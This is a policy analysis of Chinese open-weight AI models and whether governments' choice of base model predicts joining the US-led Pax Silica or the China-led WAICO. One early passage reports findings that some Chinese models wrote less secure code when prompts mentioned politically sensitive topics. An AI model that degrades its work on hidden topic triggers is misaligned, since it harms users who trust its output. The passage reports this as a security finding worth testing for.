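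Further training can change a model's answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts on topics the original avoided. It published the result as R1 1776 and reported that the model answered such questions without losing its reasoning ability. The researcher Can Rager and colleagues later tested a 70-billion-weight version. The full version still answered the questions, but a compressed copy again refused in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Ministries often compress models to fit their servers, so they should test the compressed copy.

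The same researchers also found signs of censorship in a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama. A ministry could therefore choose a model with an American base and still get Chinese political censorship.

The House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A ministry that tested only for biased answers would miss the weaker code security.

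### The comparison with Huawei

American officials often compare Chinese models with telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small US carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove the equipment, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later.

The House chairmen think models could be worse than telecom equipment, because officials can find a radio on a tower, while anyone can copy a model, rename it and put it into other products. This is a fair security concern, since a flaw could spread without anyone tracking it. But it has little to do with dependence, because a supplier gains no leverage from copies it cannot reach or switch off.

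Sharma thinks the comparison holds for what countries build around a model, but not for the weight file itself. Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national telecom network, without asking it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had to repay the loan over more than a decade, and had awarded enormous contracts without competition. It split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Sharma thinks China's power came from being the supplier that customers had to return to, and she stresses that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of Chinese state espionage through a Huawei backdoor.

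She finds the same pattern around AI models. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Engineers who learn on Huawei's systems will probably recommend them later.

The comparison is convincing where a government buys the whole package on credit, because it then has a debt, a data centre full of one company's equipment and staff who know little else. It is much weaker where a government only downloads a model. Ethiopia needed years and a rival supplier to regain some choice, whereas a government using Qwen can run it on rented American servers from the start. Sharma herself says African sovereign AI projects rely heavily on US cloud services and grants. Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese base models. Sharma suggests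 watching whether that mixing stops, which would be a better warning sign than a further rise in downloads.

### State strategy and commercial motives

The House report calls the release of open weights "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". As evidence, the chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds and subsidised computing help the labs bear heavy losses, and the chairmen read the new licences as a sign that the labs have begun to make money from users' dependence.

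This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want foreign users to become dependent, but weaker evidence that the labs publish their weights for that reason. The Takshashila paper found no sign that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and argues that Beijing decided to support openness after seeing the worldwide reaction. It also describes ordinary business reasons: training costs are relatively low, free models hurt American rivals that charge for theirs, and hundreds of Chinese labs have been competing in a price war.

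In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational, but that laggards might do it to cause disruption. By August 2025 Moonshot had published K2, and he said openness helped the company find customers, such as a start-up building a legal assistant on the model. His change of mind is consistent with Moonshot being behind and needing users.

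*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wider adoption leads to improvements and then to further adoption. Such a loop would serve both the companies and the state, so its existence doesn't show which of them is in charge. Stanford HAI considers government support substantial but not the only cause of the models' success, and sees no guarantee that the support will continue.

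The original motive matters less to a country deciding whether to build on Qwen than what happens when the interests of Beijing and the labs diverge. Alibaba and Moonshot lose money if foreign customers leave, so they have good reason to keep supplying them. Under the October proposal, Beijing could overrule them by barring a lab from releasing its next model abroad. In the two cases made public that month, Beijing let the labs go ahead.

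## How governments try to turn model choice into alignment, and with what result

The White House set out its policy on open models in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in an archive of AI laws and policies, argues that some open models may become standards for businesses and researchers around the world. This gives the models "geostrategic value", according to the plan, and the United States needs leading ones "founded on American values". The passage does not explain how a standard that anyone can copy would give Washington influence over the people who copy it.

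### The AI Action Plan and American open models

The plan's recommendations on open models are modest and almost entirely domestic. It asks federal agencies to make it easier for start-ups and academics to rent large amounts of computing power without long contracts, give researchers more access to private companies' models and data, and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The White House left the decision to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan also told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, which led to the DeepSeek tests that CAISI published that autumn.

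On the day the plan came out, President Trump also signed an order creating an AI export programme aimed at foreign governments. American companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and federal agencies help with financing. Buyers still need the supplier for repairs, spare parts and cloud services, so the programme offers Washington more lasting influence than a free download does. The model in the package doesn't have to be open.

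American companies published more open models after the plan, though mostly for their own reasons. OpenAI released GPT-OSS two weeks later, but it had already said in March that it would release an open-weight model. Nvidia began releasing its Nemotron 3 models in December 2025, and it sells more chips when more organisations run their own AI. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models.

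Meta, by contrast, kept its Muse Spark model closed. This matters more for governments than for most users, because Meta's older Llama models are still the most common base for government-backed projects. When those projects need a new base, Meta may not have a current open model. The White House could do little about this because it had left release decisions to companies.

### Restrictions on Chinese models in the United States

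The restrictions American authorities have adopted mostly cover their own systems. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices within about a month of R1's release. The defence policy act that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

Broader measures have remained proposals. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would have banned all imports of Chinese AI technology. The "AI bill of materials" in the November 2026 House report would require only disclosure.

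A government can reasonably bar models from a supplier it distrusts on its own devices, and doing so costs the private sector nothing. A general ban would be much harder to justify. It would take cheap models away from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and inspectors would struggle to find renamed and retrained copies. It also wouldn't remove copies abroad. If the worry is that Indonesia or Egypt will build on Qwen, a ban in the United States doesn't give either country a better alternative.

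### Pax Silica and WAICO

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the group, told IANS that it had 24 members by late June 2026 (*AI security*, 2026). Bean also counts the European Union and Taiwan, in addition to those 24 (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). Italy joined at the end of July.

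The declaration is non-binding, and members promise each other fairly little. According to Stanciuc's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026), members share investment opportunities in AI projects and are expected in return to take part in joint projects and coordinate export controls. A looser group of 35 countries, including Pax Silica members, signed a statement on "AI opportunity" in June 2026. Its signatories prefer pro-growth policies to strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

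Ten members went further in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, agreeing to draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need protection and proposing five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security. According to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*, Helberg told the Financial Times that he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

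WAICO has a more formal structure. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Nine more had joined by mid-August. China ratified the agreement in November, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman still gave the number of founding members as 38 at a briefing (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

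The WAICO agreement commits members to the broad aims of respect for the UN Charter, international cooperation, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The Foreign Ministry wants the organisation to concentrate on practical cooperation and training in developing countries. Beijing presents its wider policy as respect for "digital sovereignty". It wrote in a paper for a UN meeting in July that every country may choose its own path of technological development (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). That principle would make it awkward for China to demand that WAICO members avoid American technology.

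Neither group has yet limited its members' cooperation with the other side, which is the hardest condition for a bloc to meet. Pax Silica aims to reduce its members' reliance on adversaries for AI models, chips and minerals, but the framework is non-binding, so a member can build its national model on Qwen without breaking any rule.

### The draft letter to 35 countries

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that would add a limit on which other initiatives Pax Silica members can join, a story the Jerusalem Post carried as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. Addressing the 35 signatories of the June statement, the department writes that membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It adds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", but doesn't name China. In June,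 Helberg had called the coalition "very flexible".

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether the wording would change first. There is still no public confirmation that it was sent.

Governments have not acted as if they had to choose between the blocs. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported that Singapore's digital minister told parliament in September that the country had received an invitation to WAICO and was considering it. In November, Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Kazakhstan, whose double membership had alarmed Washington, did not sign that month, but neither did most other Pax Silica members, including the Philippines. Press reports in November still listed Kazakhstan as a member.

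The passages that Reuters quoted concern membership of organisations. They contain no demand to stop using Chinese models, which would be hard to enforce against a ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers. The penalty is exclusion from the coalition. An excluded country would lose investment and joint projects but keep access to American open models, because anyone can download them. Even if the department sends the letter, a government could comply by staying out of WAICO while continuing to build on Qwen.

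### Government-backed models and memberships

If the models a country builds on determine its bloc, governments that build on Chinese models should lean towards WAICO, and those that build on American models towards Pax Silica. The best data for checking this come from CNAS, which tracks 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. These projects reflect government choices better than Hugging Face downloads do, because a government chose to pay for each one.

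About three-fifths of the foreign base models in these sovereign AI projects are American, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

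The totals are small, and many governments don't disclose which models they build on. In CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, only 25 of roughly 63 model projects have a disclosed base model, and 14 of those use Llama. Another 21 train a model from scratch, which leaves about 17 whose base is unknown. A government that expects American disapproval has a reason not to disclose that it uses Qwen. If half of those 17 had a Chinese base, Chinese models would be about as common as Llama.

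The table compares six governments' model choices with their group memberships. One of its sources is a September 2026 Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復*. It lists Singapore and the Philippines as the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups.

| Country | Government-backed models | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Uses Qwen | Signed December 2025 | Invited; undecided in September 2026 |
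| United Arab Emirates | Uses Qwen | Signed January 2026 | Not a member in September 2026 |
| Thailand | Uses Qwen | Not a member in September 2026 | Not among the Southeast Asian founders |
| South Korea | Trains its own from scratch | Signed December 2025 | Not a member in September 2026 |
| Malaysia | Not on CNAS's list of users of Chinese bases | Not a member in September 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
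| Kazakhstan | AlemLLM, with help from 01.AI | Signed June 2026 | Signed July 2026 |

Contrary to the claim, countries have not consistently joined the group whose models they use. Singapore is the clearest counterexample. Its national AI programme released a Qwen-based version of SEA-LION, its language model for Southeast Asia, in November 2025, and the government joined the American group by signing the Pax Silica Declaration the following month. The UAE also uses Qwen and joined the American group. Malaysia joined the Chinese group, although CNAS doesn't list it among the countries whose projects use a Chinese base model.

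The index's first edition, from April 2026, showed the same pattern. Three of four Qwen-based projects that CNAS added for 2025 were in Thailand, a US treaty ally, and the UAE, a close US partner.

Kazakhstan fits the claim best, but only in part. It had a Chinese-assisted national model, AlemLLM, and joined the Chinese organisation, but it had signed up with Washington a few weeks earlier. AlemLLM is also a poor example of what open weights can do. CNAS reports that its base was proprietary, and 01.AI's engineers helped to build it. That kind of working relationship could plausibly bring two governments closer, but downloading a model from Hugging Face doesn't create one.

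Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where Microsoft found the highest DeepSeek shares outside China, all signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. But their disputes with the United States began before DeepSeek released R1 and could explain both the chatbot use and the signatures.

Six countries are too few for a statistical test, and both groups are less than a year old. The table also can't rule out the possibility that model choice affects policy slowly, as engineers and officials get used to Chinese systems. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that a government's choice of base model already predicts which side it will take. In most countries, different people probably make the two decisions. A research agency picks the model that handles Thai or Malay best, while foreign and trade ministries decide which declarations to sign.

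### Malaysia and the Huawei chips

One government, Malaysia's, announced a Chinese model and Chinese chips together. In a speech on 19 May 2025, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching said Malaysia would be the first country to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers at national scale. She said it would install 3,000 of Huawei's chips by 2026 and that DeepSeek would make one of its models available to the country.

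Washington had warned companies days earlier that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to the speech by writing on social media that "the full Chinese stack is here", and argued that American companies needed more freedom to compete with it.

By the next day, the minister's office had told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei, without giving a reason. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. The trade ministry then described the project as a private venture by a local company that was not part of any agreement between governments.

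The timing strongly suggests that American pressure worked, though the Malaysian government never said so, and the project may have been less advanced than the speech implied. Malaysia retracted only the Huawei part of the announcement. Its developers could download DeepSeek's weights on the day of the speech and still can. Washington could threaten Malaysia's fast-growing data centre industry, which depends on Nvidia's chips, but it had no comparable way to stop people using a free model.

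Malaysia's retreat on Huawei's chips didn't settle its alignment either. Fourteen months later it became a founding signatory of WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation. Evidently the retreat did not oblige Malaysia to stay out, or perhaps the government thought joining was an easy way to restore some balance.

### Chips, minerals and doubts about American supply

Chips explain the UAE's choices better than models do. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government AI cloud runs on more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors and Oracle's software. The Emiratis could replace Qwen with another open model within months, but they have no equally good replacement for the processors. The same is true of many other countries. CNAS finds Nvidia chips in 45 percent of the infrastructure projects it tracks, and considers it hard to imagine a national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of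 American technology. South Korean developers trained A.X K1 from scratch to reduce reliance on foreign closed models, but they needed more than 1,000 Nvidia processors for about 73 days to do it.

Washington values Kazakhstan for its large reserves of the minerals that advanced chips require. China has a near-monopoly on such minerals and has used it to retaliate against American tariffs, so the State Department would lose a potential supplier by expelling Kazakhstan. This makes Kazakhstan, the only country that has actually joined both groups, one of the hardest to punish and gives it unusual freedom.

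Older security ties account for much of the rest. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had been American treaty allies for decades, and Israel and Singapore were close military partners. All six signed on the first day, and they would probably have done so regardless of which models their developers downloaded.

Some reasons for joining WAICO do involve technology. Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher at Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, thinks membership would give Singapore access to AI technology that it cannot develop alone, and make it less reliant on the United States and its partners. If so, demand for Chinese technology could lead to alignment after all. But Singapore already has Qwen without being a member, so WAICO would have to attract it with something that isn't free to download, such as training, computing power or a say in standards. Chong Ja Ian,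 a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, stresses the say in standards, provided that the organisation turns out to be independent and effective.

The United States has also given governments a reason to avoid relying solely on its closed models. In 2026 Washington blocked access to a US frontier model, which showed users of closed American models that they could lose access through a decision they had no part in. Using an open model, whether Chinese or American, reduces that risk. CNAS advises Washington to make access to American AI more predictable. It considers full foreign adoption of the American stack neither realistic nor wise, because even close allies would not accept so much dependence.

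Governments that fear being cut off may train their own models instead of turning to Beijing. A growing number are doing so, and CNAS attributes this to that fear. It puts from-scratch models at about 40 percent of all model projects, although the 21 in its index make up only a third. These models are much weaker than the best American and Chinese ones, but they can be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The share of tracked infrastructure and model projects with no disclosed foreign partner, American or Chinese, rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026.
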